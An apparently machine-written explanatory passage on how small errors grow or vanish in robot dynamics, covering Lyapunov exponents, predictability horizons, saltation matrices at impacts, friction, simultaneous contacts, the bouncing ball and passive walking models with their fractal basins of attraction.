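# Chaotic and contact-rich robot dynamics: how tiny action differences lead to different outcomes

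## Small errors, closed loops and Lyapunov exponents

Robots that walk or grasp push against the ground or objects, and their motion can depend heavily on very small differences in posture or motor commands. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) started a simulated two-legged walker from almost identical postures, with the torso angle shifted by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The controller and simulator were deterministic, yet the runs diverged after about 50 steps and ended with clearly different total rewards.

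How fast such differences grow is a separate question from whether the growth changes anything the robot's user cares about, and treating the two as the same causes much confusion. The terms for distinguishing them come partly from control engineering and partly from chaos theory.

### States, actions and the loop between them

The state of a robot is the list of numbers that, together with the commands it receives, fixes what it does next. For the walker the list has 18 entries: the position and velocity of the torso, its angle and rate of turn, and the angle and angular velocity of each hip, knee and ankle. An action is the command to the motors at one control step. A policy, written π, is the rule that turns a state (in practice, a sensor reading of the state) into an action. Often it is a neural network that has learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a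 numerical reward. The physics supplies the remaining piece, a function f that gives the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), with a(t) = π(s(t)).

An episode is one run of the policy from a starting state to a fixed end time or a terminating event such as a fall. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often discounted by a factor γ per step. The outcome is the qualitative result, such as whether the robot stayed upright or fell, or whether it placed or dropped the object. Episodes with the same outcome can have different returns. For example, a walker that staggers for a thousand steps may have a much lower return than one that strides, even though both are still standing at the end.

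The policy and the physics together form a closed loop, in which each action depends on the state that earlier actions produced. A robot that plays a fixed list of commands regardless of what happens runs in open loop. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) covers action chunking, a common intermediate case in which the policy chooses several actions at once and the robot carries them all out before the policy receives a new state.

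The same error can shrink in open loop and grow in closed loop, or the reverse, so *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measures the two cases separately. Its open-loop test changes one action and replays the rest unchanged. Its closed-loop test needs a trained policy, because recovery from an error depends on the controller as well as the robot.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a policy trained to copy an expert controller can accumulate errors that grow exponentially with the length of the episode. This can happen even when the robot's dynamics, both alone and under the expert's control, damp out disturbances exponentially fast. The learned policy forms a new closed loop with the robot, which may not be stable even though the expert's loop is.

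### From an action error to a state error

Suppose one action is off by a small amount da, perhaps because of rounding or a noisy sensor. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model sensor error by altering the observation the policy receives while leaving the robot's true state unchanged, so the error can affect the physics only through the action.

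It enters quickly. Write B for the sensitivity of the next state to the action (a matrix, since both have several entries). Then

f(s, a + da) ≈ f(s, a) + B da,

and one step later the action error has become a state error of about B da. From there the closed loop takes over. Write A for the sensitivity of the next state to the present one, and K for the sensitivity of the policy's action to the state. A small state error ds then evolves as

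ds(t+1) ≈ (A + BK) ds(t).

The BK term is the policy's reaction to the error, which can reduce the error or make it worse. As an invented example, suppose a robot's only state variable is its lean, which grows by a factor of 1.2 per step without correction. Then A = 1.2, and let B = 0.5. A policy with K = −0.8 lowers the factor to 0.8, so the lean shrinks toward zero. A policy with K = −5 reacts more strongly and makes the factor −1.3, so it overcorrects and the robot leans further each step, alternating sides.

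Experiments that perturb the state are also relevant to action errors, because after one step an action error is a perturbation of the state, and the same loop carries it forward. The two perturbations start in different directions, however, because an experimenter can tilt a simulated torso directly, whereas a motor error first changes how fast the joints turn. Over many steps the initial direction usually matters less, since almost any small error picks up some component along the fastest-growing direction, and that component comes to dominate. The argument also assumes that f is smooth near the perturbed state, an assumption that can fail when a foot strikes the ground.

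### The maximal Lyapunov exponent

Run the same closed loop from s(0) and again from a state a tiny distance |δs(0)| away, and let |δs(t)| be the distance between the runs after t steps. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is

λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (|δs(0)| → 0) (1/t) ln( |δs(t)| / |δs(0)| ).

The gap between two runs that start close together grows, on average, like e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is 0.16 per control step, the gap grows by a factor of about 1.17 each step and doubles roughly every 4.3 steps.

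When taking the limits, the initial gap has to shrink to zero before t goes to infinity. A robot's joint positions and speeds have a finite range, so any gap of finite size must eventually stop growing. If t went to infinity first, the logarithm would stay below a fixed bound while t kept rising, and even a very sensitive system would never have a positive exponent.

When the exponent is negative, runs that start close together converge to the same trajectory, as when a walker trips slightly and recovers its gait. With λ = −0.16, a gap of 0.01 falls below 0.0001 in about 29 steps.

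Motion is chaotic if it stays within bounds and has a positive Lyapunov exponent. A standard example is the logistic map, x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)), for which λ = ln 2. Small gaps between runs double per step on average, but x never leaves the interval from 0 to 1. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) uses this family of maps to distinguish predicting a single run from predicting the distribution of values over many steps. Two neighbouring runs soon become unrelated, but histograms of the values they visit settle to the same shape. A chaotic walker might likewise put its feet in different places on every run but walk at the same average speed.

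If the gap grows and nothing confines the motion, the system is unstable rather than chaotic, as when a speed rises by 17% per step without limit. Young and Pugeault distinguish the two by the sum of the system's Lyapunov exponents. A system has as many exponents as its state has dimensions, and their sum gives the rate at which a small ball of starting states grows or shrinks in volume. They classify a system with a positive λ as chaotic if the sum is negative and unstable if the sum is positive. This rule is convenient for machines that lose energy to friction, but it doesn't hold for all systems. When the logistic map is chaotic, its only exponent is positive, so the sum is positive too, yet the motion stays bounded because the map folds the interval back onto itself. Telling chaos from instability in general therefore requires checking whether the motion is bounded.

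### How long before an error matters

Exponential growth turns directly into a predictability horizon. Let d be the initial error and D the largest error that one can tolerate. Setting d e^(λT) equal to D and solving for T gives the formula that Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, use for chaotic systems in general:

T = (1/λ) ln(D/d).

Young and Pugeault measured an exponent of 0.1614 for one learned controller on the walking task. With λ rounded to 0.16, d = 0.0001 and D = 1, the natural logarithm of D/d is 9.21 and T is about 58 steps, in episodes that last 1,000. Better sensors or finer arithmetic that made d ten times smaller would add only about 14 steps. Halving λ would double T to about 115 steps, and matching that by reducing d alone would require d = 0.00000001.

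The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is about 6 steps here. Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe it as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. That is too pessimistic when the initial error is small, since an error of 0.0001 grows only to about 0.00026 after 6 steps. The Lyapunov time works better as a unit for measuring horizons, and the horizon above is a little over nine Lyapunov times.

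The calculation so far assumes a single error at the start. If a new error of size d enters at every step, always in the growing direction, the total is a geometric series that reaches D after about 46 steps instead of 58. Later errors add relatively little in a chaotic loop because the first few have had the longest time to grow. In a convergent loop where errors shrink at the matching rate, by a factor of e^(−0.16) per step, the total never exceeds about 6.8 times d, however long the episode runs. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* draws a similar contrast for policies that learn by imitation, whose error per action, measured on the expert's own states, can be exponentially smaller than their trajectory error in closed loop.

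### What the exponent leaves open

The Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average, and single runs can differ greatly from it. Boffetta and colleagues repeatedly computed the prediction horizon for the Lorenz system, a three-equation model that was an early example of chaos. At one parameter setting, the exponent was 0.90 and the horizon averaged 10.8 time units, with a variance of 3.1. At another, the exponent was 1.18 and the average horizon fell to 8.2, but the variance rose to 19.8, with a long tail of starting points that stayed predictable for much longer than the formula predicts.

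The exponent λ also describes the growth of infinitesimal errors, whereas real errors are finite. For finite errors, according to *Predictability in the large*, the horizon may be unrelated to λ. Boffetta and colleagues give the example of a light asteroid that moves chaotically among planets. The planets remain predictable even when the asteroid's faint pull on them is included, although the whole system then has a large positive exponent, which by the formula should make them unpredictable. The error in the asteroid's position grows until the asteroid can't be forecast, then levels off, and the planets receive only a weak random perturbation. A robot could behave similarly, with an ankle that jitters unpredictably while the torso holds its course. The figure of 58 steps is also only a rough estimate, because a tolerance of 1 is not small in a state that mixes metres, radians and speeds.

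The exponent λ also does not indicate whether two diverging runs will end differently. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) analyses a simple system in which the policy multiplies the state by a number θ greater than 1, and the result, cut off at −1 and 1, is the next state. At the point 0 the exponent is ln θ. If θ is chosen so that this is 0.16, a run from 0.0001 reaches 1 in 58 steps, and a run from −0.0001 reaches −1 in the same time. If 1 stands for upright and −1 for fallen, a difference of 0.0002 in the starting state decides the outcome. The gap between runs from 0.0001 and 0.0002 grows at the same rate at first, but it peaks at nearly 0.5 around step 53 and then closes because both runs reach 1. The system is not chaotic, but as Wang and colleagues note, an unstable balance point is enough for a positive exponent.

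Learned controllers show both patterns. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) reports policies for a simulated walking humanoid with an average Lyapunov exponent of 0.19, higher than in the worked example. Their average return was about 920 out of 1,000, so most of those episodes must have gone well. The paper also includes a run in which the humanoid fell over, and attributes the fall to the unstable dynamics.

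### Per-step action certificates

A per-step action certificate is a proof about the policy at one given state. If the policy picks from a short list of actions, the proof can show that its choice does not change. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines the certificate as the largest ε for which π(s + δ) = π(s) whenever the observation error δ is no larger than ε. For motor commands, which vary continuously and unavoidably change somewhat, Zhang and colleagues compute a bound U such that |π(ŝ) − π(s)| ≤ U for every observation ŝ within the allowed error.

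*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) distinguishes proofs about the policy's choices from proofs of a lower bound on the total reward. Reward proofs cover whole episodes and are much harder to obtain, as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) points out in comparing sequential decisions with one-step predictions. A robot's action changes the state, whereas an image classifier's label has no effect on the next image. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) names this feedback into later inputs and rewards as a basic difference between the two problems.

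In the notation above, the certificate bounds da and, through B, the state error that each step adds. The proof does not cover A or the product of all the later steps. What does a certificate at every step of an episode imply about whether the robot is still standing at the end?

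## The mathematics of contact: when impacts and friction amplify errors and when they remove them

Whether a bounded action error can make a robot fall depends on the product of the sensitivities of all later steps, and these sensitivities vary most when bodies touch. An average step of the simulated walker multiplied an error by about 1.17, while a single collision can multiply an error by 68 or reduce it to zero.

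### A particle bouncing off a disc

The simplest collision that amplifies errors involves a point particle and a fixed disc of radius R. The particle flies a distance L in a straight line and bounces off the disc as light bounces off a mirror. Let φ be the angle between its path and the perpendicular to the surface at the point of impact, so φ = 0 is a head-on hit.

Suppose the particle sets off with a small error dθ in its direction. After the flight it is off to one side by L dθ. Because it meets the surface at a slant, the point of impact shifts along the disc by L dθ / cos φ, and because the disc curves, the perpendicular at the new point has turned by L dθ / (R cos φ). Turning a mirror turns the reflected ray by twice as much. On a convex surface this turn adds to the original error, so the collision multiplies the direction error by

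1 + 2L / (R cos φ).

*Deterministic Chaos and the Foundations of the Kinetic Theory of Gases* gives the same law in optical form, 1/ρ⁺ = 1/ρ⁻ + 2/(R cos φ). Here ρ⁻ and ρ⁺ are the distances, just before and just after the collision, back to the point from which neighbouring paths fan out. Setting ρ⁻ = L recovers the factor above.

With L = 1 m, R = 3 cm and a head-on hit, each collision multiplies a direction error by about 68. Five such collisions multiply it by roughly 1.4 billion. An initial error of one billionth of a radian therefore grows to about 0.02 radians, or just over one degree, after four collisions and to the order of one radian after five. Aiming a thousand times more accurately would delay the divergence by fewer than two collisions. Off-centre hits amplify errors more, with a factor of about 134 at φ = 60 degrees.

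From the second collision onward, neighbouring paths also start each flight slightly apart, which raises the factor to about 69. *A finite-time exponent for random Ehrenfest gas* (2014), following the mathematician Sinai, therefore uses 2 + 2L/(R cos φ) for the growth in separation. The logarithm of this factor, averaged over angles and flight lengths and divided by the mean flight time, is the maximal Lyapunov exponent of the Lorentz gas, a system in which a particle moves among scattered discs. *Diffusion in the Lorentz gas* (2014) attributes the strong chaos to the discs' convex shape, which spreads out a parallel beam at every collision.

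A flat wall has infinite R, so the factor is 1 and the direction error doesn't change. Inside a hollow surface, the turn of the perpendicular counteracts the original error, and the factor becomes 1 − 2L/(R cos φ). If a particle flies 0.5 m and hits the inside of a bowl of radius 1 m head-on, the factor is zero, so paths that started in slightly different directions are parallel after the bounce.

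The error amplification factor also depends on the distance to the obstacle. For a fingertip that starts 1 mm from a peg of radius 3 cm, the factor is only 1.07. The enormous error growth in the Lorentz gas requires long free flights between convex obstacles, which most robot hands and feet do not make.

### The saltation matrix

When a robot's foot lands, its velocity changes abruptly, and a run with a small state error also lands at a slightly different time. The saltation matrix, Ξ, accounts for both effects on that error. *Saltation Matrices* (Kong, Payne and colleagues, 2023) derives it for robots and surveys its uses, including in power electronics and models of neurons.

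Let c(s) be the clearance between foot and ground, so that contact happens at c = 0. Let F⁻ and F⁺ be the rates at which the state changes just before and just after contact. The reset r turns the state just before contact into the state just after it: positions stay the same and velocities jump. D marks a derivative with respect to the state. For a surface that does not itself move, an error ds⁻ before contact becomes ds⁺ = Ξ ds⁻ after it, where

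Ξ = Dr + (F⁺ − Dr F⁻) Dc / (Dc F⁻).

The term Dr is the effect of the velocity jump on an error if the foot lands at the same moment in both runs. The rest corrects for the difference in landing time. A foot that is slightly too high lands late by a time −Dc ds⁻ / (Dc F⁻). During that time it keeps moving at the old rate F⁻, while the foot in the other run already moves at the new rate F⁺.

A ball dropped on a level floor makes a short worked example. Let v be its speed on arrival, g the acceleration due to gravity and e the coefficient of restitution, which is the rebound speed divided by the arrival speed. Working through the formula gives

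height error after = −e × (height error before)

velocity error after = (1 + e)(g/v) × (height error before) − e × (velocity error before).

Here the denominator Dc F⁻ is the arrival speed v. With e = 0.5 and v = 3 m/s, a height error of one micrometre produces a velocity error of about 5 micrometres per second. At v = 3 cm/s, the same height error produces a velocity error of about 490 micrometres per second. This matrix entry grows without limit as v approaches zero, and the matrix is undefined at v = 0. Kong and colleagues therefore require that the state cross into contact at a nonzero speed.

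The determinant of the ball's matrix is e² at every speed, so a small patch of errors always shrinks in area, to a quarter of its size when e = 0.5. A slow impact also shears the patch into a long, thin sliver, so errors can grow in one direction even though the collision dissipates energy and reduces the patch's area.

Impacts without rebound can remove some errors completely. Kong and colleagues work through the example of a ball that hits a slope and stays on it. If the slope is frictionless, the ball slides along it, and the saltation matrix removes position and velocity errors perpendicular to the surface but leaves errors along the slope unchanged. The reset alone doesn't account for the removal of position errors, which happens because every ball ends up on the surface whether it lands early or late. A slow approach doesn't amplify errors in this case, because the numerator in the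 saltation matrix shrinks along with the denominator, so the matrix is the same at any speed.

If friction instead stops the ball where it lands, a slow approach again amplifies errors in height. Suppose a ball moves horizontally at 1 m/s above a level floor while sinking at 1 cm/s. Each extra micrometre of height then moves the point where it sticks by 100 micrometres.

Breaking contact is gentler than making it. When a foot lifts off, the contact force has already fallen to zero, so the dynamics match on both sides of the event and Ξ leaves errors unchanged. In a control step that contains one landing, the smooth sensitivities before and after it, A₁ and A₂, combine with Ξ to give

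ds(t+1) ≈ A₂ Ξ A₁ ds(t).

Kong and colleagues cite work on two-legged robots whose designers added the size of Ξ to the objective that the controller minimises, to limit the divergence that impacts cause.

### Grazing contacts

A swinging foot that barely touches the ground at its lowest point has zero speed toward the ground at contact. A slightly higher swing misses the ground, and a slightly lower one clips it.

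Near its lowest point the foot follows a parabola with upward acceleration a. If it would dip to a depth u below ground level without the ground in the way, it strikes the ground at speed √(2au), and the impact changes its velocity by (1 + e)√(2au). With a = 10 m/s² and e = 0.5, a dip of one micrometre changes the velocity by 6.7 mm/s. A dip a hundred times smaller still changes it by 0.67 mm/s, only ten times less.

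This square-root law is central to the map Nordmark derived for oscillators that hit a stop. The map calculates the state at each cycle from the state at the previous one. It is linear when the oscillator misses the stop and gains a square-root term when it hits (*Singularity in the discrete-time model of impacting mechanical systems*, 2015). Near grazing, this term dominates the linear ones (*Stochastic Regular Grazing Bifurcations*, 2012).

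In units where the constants equal 1, an error of 10⁻⁶ grows a thousandfold to 10⁻³, and an error of 10⁻¹² grows a millionfold to 10⁻⁶. An error of size u grows by a factor of 1/√u, which has no upper limit as u shrinks. There is therefore no Lipschitz constant, meaning no finite number K such that the difference between two outputs is always at most K times the difference between the inputs.

The error after a graze still goes to zero as the error before it does, but more slowly. Reducing the later error by a factor of ten requires reducing the earlier one by a factor of a hundred. For comparison, an error growing at the walker's average rate takes about 43 control steps to increase a thousandfold.

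Two things limit this error growth. First, the stretching acts in only one direction. *Singularity in the discrete-time model of impacting mechanical systems* proves that the determinant of the map's derivative stays the same across the grazing condition, as it did for the dropped ball. Second, after a graze has separated two runs, they are no longer close together at the edge of contact, so the same extreme growth does not automatically repeat on the next cycle. It may recur if the motion keeps returning to the edge. *Grazing bifurcations of linear impact oscillators in the zero damping limit* (2026) cites Nordmark's work on non-periodic motion caused by grazing, but also a study in which resonance stabilises an oscillator near grazing.

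### Sticking and sliding

Friction switches the dynamics between sticking and sliding, even without a collision. In the common Coulomb model, a contact sticks as long as the sideways force stays below the static friction coefficient times the normal force. Once it slides, friction equals the normal force times a kinetic coefficient, which is often smaller than the static one.

Suppose a 1 kg block is at rest with a static friction coefficient of 0.5, so that it starts to move at a push of 4.9 newtons. A push of 4.899 newtons does not move it. If the kinetic friction coefficient is 0.4, a push of 4.901 newtons moves it about 49 cm in the first second. If the kinetic coefficient is also 0.5, the same push moves it only half a millimetre in that time, because friction does not drop when sliding begins.

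Kong and colleagues find the same contrast in the saltation matrix. The switch from sticking to sliding leaves small errors unchanged if the static and kinetic friction coefficients are equal, but generally changes them if the coefficients differ. The result then depends on the exact difference. Where it suits the contact, they suggest a friction model in which the two coefficients match at the switch. This makes the calculation less sensitive to errors in the coefficients, but does not change how a real surface behaves.

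The switch from sliding to sticking can remove an error in velocity. If two blocks start sliding at slightly different speeds and friction stops them both, they end with a velocity of exactly zero and differ only in where they stopped. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a block launched at 1 m/s stops after about 10 cm, and an extra millimetre per second moves the stopping point by 0.2 mm.

Rigid-body models with dry friction can also allow more than one motion from the same state. *Friction induced reverse chatter in rigid body mechanisms* (Nordmark, Dankowicz and Champneys, 2011) examines this problem in planar mechanisms, whose equations can allow both sustained contact and free flight. In the cases known as Painlevé's paradox, contact can persist even though the forces other than the contact force would pull the bodies apart.

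Walking models that assume feet never slip can hide this problem. *Painlevé's paradox and dynamic jamming in simple models of passive dynamic walking* shows that a small foot slip can lead two standard walking models into the paradox, or into dynamic jamming, in which the contact force grows without limit. This can happen even when ground friction is large. A gait that is stable against every disturbance that keeps the feet in place may therefore still be vulnerable to a small slip, such as one on loose gravel.

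### Two contacts at once

When two feet land together, the result can depend on which one touches first. Suppose a rigid body of mass m and moment of inertia I falls level at speed v onto two frictionless feet, each a horizontal distance b from the body's centre, with mb²/I = 1/2. Neither foot rebounds from its own impact.

If the left foot lands first, it stops, and the impact slows the body and starts turning it. The right foot then lands at two-thirds of v, and this impact kicks the left foot back up at about 0.22v. If the right foot lands first, the right foot comes up instead. If both feet land at exactly the same moment, the body stops completely.

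In this model, any tilt, however small, determines which foot rises. This is worse than grazing, where a small enough error has only a small effect. Kong and colleagues describe the Bouligand derivative, which combines the saltation matrices for the different orders of contact. Such a derivative requires the different orders to give the same result as the error approaches zero, and in this example they do not.

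Real feet deform, so for very small tilts the two impacts overlap in time and the jump becomes a steep but continuous change. The jump may also be harmless, since a body that rocks briefly onto one foot can still settle on both, with the same outcome whichever foot touched first.

The order of simultaneous impacts is unknowable, which makes the resulting velocity uncertain. *Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (Halm and Posa, 2021) therefore presents a model that returns a set of possible results instead of a single velocity. Halm and Posa's earlier paper, *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts* (2019), treats the same non-uniqueness. Many other models select one result by a rule, such as dissipating as much energy as possible, and a motion planned with such a model may succeed in the model only because of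 the rule.

Legged robots face a related ambiguity at every step because one foot lands while the other is still on the ground. Remy (2017), in *Ambiguous collision outcomes and sliding with infinite friction*, examines the usual assumption that contact points do not slide. For some postures and body parameters, the equations have no valid solution in which the trailing foot lifts off or stays put, so it must slide, even with infinite friction. In other postures, the collision has more than one valid solution.

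### A ball on a moving paddle

The bouncing ball shows how repeated impacts can cancel errors without sensing. A heavy paddle moves up and down in open loop as A sin(ωt), and a ball bounces on it once per cycle at a constant height.

Luo and Han (1996), in *The Dynamics of a Bouncing Ball with a Sinusoidally Vibrating Table Revisited*, linearise the exact map from one bounce to the next. An error has two parts, one in the time of impact and one in the ball's velocity, so the map's derivative is a two-by-two matrix. Its determinant is e². If a now stands for the paddle's acceleration at impact, its trace is

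1 + e² + (1 + e)² a/g.

Errors die out when both eigenvalues of the matrix, the factors by which it stretches errors along its two special directions, are smaller than 1 in size. For a two-by-two matrix whose determinant is e², with e below 1, this means that the trace must lie between −(1 + e²) and 1 + e². Solving for a gives

−2g(1 + e²)/(1 + e)² < a < 0.

The paddle must be rising and slowing down when it hits the ball, but not slowing too sharply. For a coefficient of restitution of e = 0.5, Morice, Siegler and colleagues (2007) calculate that its acceleration must be between −10.9 and 0 m/s².

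A ball that has flown too high comes down late. By then a decelerating paddle is moving more slowly, so it hits the ball less hard and the next flight is shorter. An accelerating paddle would hit a late ball harder and make the error worse. *Robust Closed-Loop Control of the Bouncing Ball* interprets the paddle's acceleration as a feedback gain that the mechanics supply without a sensor.

*Open loop stable control strategies for robot juggling* (Schaal and Atkeson, 1993) analysed several tasks with this kind of built-in stability and proposed it as a foundation for adding feedback. *Dynamics of a bouncing ball in human performance* (Sternad, Duarte and colleagues, 2000) investigated whether people use it. According to a later review of such experiments, *Bouncing between model and data*, people settled into hitting the ball with a decelerating racket under various conditions, although tests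 that disturbed the ball gave less straightforward results.

The same ball's motion becomes chaotic if the paddle moves too far. With e = 0.5 and a two-second paddle cycle, the steady bounce is stable for amplitudes between about 1.04 and 1.52 m, according to Luo and Han's formulas. Holmes's earlier analysis used an approximate flight time, and its upper limit corresponds to about 1.44 m. In Luo and Han's simulations, the bounce was steady at amplitudes of 1.04, 1.25 and 1.50 m and chaotic at 2.00 m.

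Just beyond the stable range, the ball alternates between two different bounces. As the amplitude increases, the pattern repeats every four bounces, then every eight, and so on, until the motion no longer repeats. This period-doubling route to chaos resembles that of the logistic map. *A periodically forced piecewise linear oscillator* notes in its summary of Holmes's findings that the motion stays bounded throughout.

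With the same ball, material and law of impact, changing only the paddle's amplitude can determine whether errors shrink or grow. At an amplitude of 1.25 m, errors halve with each bounce on average, so after ten bounces they are about a thousand times smaller. Near the steady bounce at 2.00 m, an error in one direction grows about 2.5-fold per bounce, while an error in the other shrinks to a tenth. The determinant of the matrix is 0.25 in both cases.

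In *Robust Closed-Loop Control of the Bouncing Ball*, a controller that measures only the impact times brings the ball to its target motion after two impacts in the ideal model, whatever the paddle's acceleration. The acceleration still matters when the ball's coefficient of restitution, e, varies. In simulations with noise, the ball's rebound speed varied least when the paddle decelerated at e²g/(1 + e)², or about 1.1 m/s² for e = 0.5.

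An irregular plot from an impact simulation does not prove that the model is chaotic. In *Paradoxical Chaos-Like Chattering in the Bouncing Ball System*, Schindler and Leine (2018) obtained chaos-like motion interrupted by chattering, an infinite series of ever smaller bounces in a finite time, and then showed that this motion is theoretically impossible. Their result concerns chattering and does not rule out the period-doubling route to chaos.

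### Contacts that remove uncertainty

If a robot pushes a box across a floor until it meets a wall, the box's final distance from the wall is zero wherever it started. This removes the error perpendicular to the wall completely, whereas a stable loop only shrinks an error over many steps. Later steps then have no perpendicular error to amplify unless a new one enters. Any error along the wall remains, but pushing the box into a corner removes that too.

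*An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation* (Erdmann and Mason, 1988) describes how to orient objects by tilting a tray. Each tilt slides the object against a wall, where it tends to come to rest on one of a few sides. For some objects, further tilts in a suitable order can reduce these possibilities to one, so the final orientation is completely determined without any sensor. Erdmann and Mason wrote a planner that finds such a sequence from a simple model of sliding, and they tested the results on a tray attached to an industrial robot arm. *Nonprehensile Manipulation* describes an early demonstration with an L-shaped Allen wrench.

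Erdmann and Mason acknowledged the method's limits, reporting that "sometimes the programs work". A tilt can also separate nearby starting poses. An object that hits the wall corner-first may topple clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a tiny difference in angle. Erdmann and Mason describe such events as mechanical decisions that take the place of sensing. A good sequence of tilts can include these decisions, provided every branch ends in the same pose.

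Mannam (2019), in *Model-free Sensorless Manipulation*, found that under some circumstances a long enough sequence of random actions brings an object to one final pose, without careful planning or a model of the object's properties. Two runs that start in different poses but receive the same random sequence then end in the same pose, whereas in the Lorentz gas small initial differences grow.

Whether errors grow therefore depends on the shape of the surfaces, the speed of approach, the order of contacts and what the robot does between them. For a repeated motion, Kong and colleagues multiply the saltation matrices and the sensitivities of the smooth motion between contacts over one cycle. If every eigenvalue of the product has magnitude below 1, except the one that represents a pure shift in timing, small errors in the motion die out over many cycles. They add that in dynamic grasps or parkour,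 errors can grow temporarily and make the robot fail before this long-run convergence takes effect.

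## Simple walking models: chaotic gaits, falls and the boundary between them

A walker repeats nearly the same motion at every step, so one step is the natural cycle over which to multiply its sensitivities. The simplest walking machine, the passive dynamic walker, has no motors. It is a pair of legs joined at the hip that walks down a gentle slope, gaining energy from gravity and losing some whenever a foot lands. Models of it have so few variables that researchers can map which starting states lead to steady walking and which lead to a fall.

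### From one footstep to the next

The rimless wheel, a hub with spokes but no rim, is simpler still. It rolls downhill from spoke to spoke, like a walker whose next leg is always in place. Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, study a wheel with eight one-metre spokes on a slope of 8 degrees. Its state is a single number, the rate of turn ω when the supporting spoke is exactly vertical. With ω in radians per second, their formula for the next step becomes

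ω(n+1)² ≈ 0.5 ω(n)² + 0.73.

The factor 0.5 is the share of kinetic energy left after each impact, and the constant is the net gain from gravity. The wheel settles at about 1.21 radians per second, the speed that the formula maps to itself. A wheel that is 0.1 radians per second too fast is 0.05 too fast after one step and 0.026 too fast after two. Each impact removes half the kinetic energy, so a fast wheel loses more than a slow one. *Essentials of Dynamic Walking* attributes the stability of two-legged passive walkers to the same regulating effect of heel strike.

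A two-legged walker needs more than one number. Its step map S turns the state x just after one landing into the state just after the next, and a steady gait is a state that S leaves unchanged. A small error e near that state evolves as

e(n+1) ≈ J e(n),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of S. As with the bouncing ball, the error dies out if every eigenvalue of J is smaller than 1 in size. The Lyapunov exponent λ per footstep is then the natural logarithm of the largest size, which for the wheel is ln 0.5, or −0.69.

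If an eigenvalue is negative, a step that is too long leads to one that is too short. If the eigenvalue is below −1, this alternation grows, but it often stops growing at a moderate size. The walker then alternates between long and short steps indefinitely, which is the same period doubling as in the bouncing ball.

The step map compares walkers at the moment of landing, so it ignores differences in timing. A walker that loses half a second in a stumble may return to the same gait and stay half a second behind. *Compass-Like Biped Robot Part I* (Goswami, Thuilot and Espiau, 1996) illustrates this with trajectories that move apart even though the gait is stable.

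### How the gait changes with the slope

Garcia, Chatterjee, Ruina and Coleman (1998) reduced the two-legged walker to a heavy hip on two rigid legs, with feet so light that they do not affect the hip's motion. The slope angle γ is the only parameter left. If θ is the angle of the standing leg from the perpendicular to the slope, and time is in units of the square root of leg length over gravity, the standing leg obeys

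θ'' = sin(θ − γ).

This is the equation of an upside-down pendulum. For a one-metre leg near its balance point, an error grows by a factor of 2.7 about every 0.32 seconds. Landing removes any error in the swing leg's speed at impact, because the state just afterwards depends only on the angle and speed of the leg that was standing.

On slopes below 0.015 radians (about 0.86 degrees), the model has a stable gait in which every step is the same. As the slope gets steeper than that, the gait repeats every two steps, then every four, and so on. According to *Do horizontal propulsive forces influence the nonlinear structure of locomotion?*, chaotic walking occurs between 0.01839 and 0.0189 radians, a range only about 0.03 degrees wide, and no stable gait exists above 0.019 radians.

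The compass-gait walker is a less simplified model, with mass in its legs as well as its hip. Its behaviour depends on the slope, a mass ratio and a length ratio. Goswami, Thuilot and Espiau simulated its full equations and found the same sequence of period doublings leading to chaos as the slope increased. They also showed that linearising the swing equations, as earlier work had done, makes long-term prediction impossible once the walker is far from the point of linearisation.

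*A study of the passive gait of a compass-like biped robot* reports that this walker's chaotic gait can continue indefinitely without a fall, although no two steps are identical. The states it visits form a set of dimension 2.07 within a four-dimensional state space, so the gait stays close to a thin, almost two-dimensional part of that space.

### A stable gait can still end in a fall

An undisturbed simplest walker can keep walking chaotically without falling on a slope of 0.0185 radians. On a slope of 0.01 radians, its gait is steady and small errors die out, but a hard enough shove still makes it fall. The gait's eigenvalues describe only its response to small disturbances. The basin of attraction, which is the set of states from which the walker returns to the gait, determines how large a disturbance it can recover from.

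Schwab and Wisse computed this basin for the simplest walker. Okamoto, Aoi and colleagues describe it as very small and thin, with a complicated, fractal-like shape. *How to Keep From Falling Forward* (Wisse, Schwab and colleagues, 2005) uses the same kind of analysis to conclude that the walker, though stable, can handle only very small disturbances. It proposes a simple action of the swing leg as a remedy.

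The basin shrinks as the slope increases, with sudden drops near 0.0103, 0.0135 and 0.019 radians. At the first two of these slopes, the gait still repeats every step and λ is negative, so the walker becomes much easier to knock over well before its motion becomes chaotic. Past the last drop, the chaotic gait disappears and the walker falls from any starting state.

Byl and Tedrake find that two compass-gait walker models on a smooth 4-degree slope fall within one to four steps if they start outside the basin of attraction, and walk indefinitely if they start inside it.

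### How the boundary becomes fractal

The simplest walker's basin of attraction has smooth edges on slopes below about 0.0075 radians and fractal edges on steeper slopes. Okamoto and colleagues build on work that explains this change by following the step map backwards from falling.

Let D(n) be the set of states just after landing from which the walker takes at least n more steps. Each set lies inside the one before, because a walker that can take six steps can also take five. As n grows, the sets shrink toward the basin.

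D(n + 1) is the set of all states that lead, in one step, to the part of D(n) that a walker can reach by taking a step. Because the upside-down pendulum is unstable, going back one step stretches this part of D(n) and bends it into a U. The gap inside the U is a slit of states from which the walker falls.

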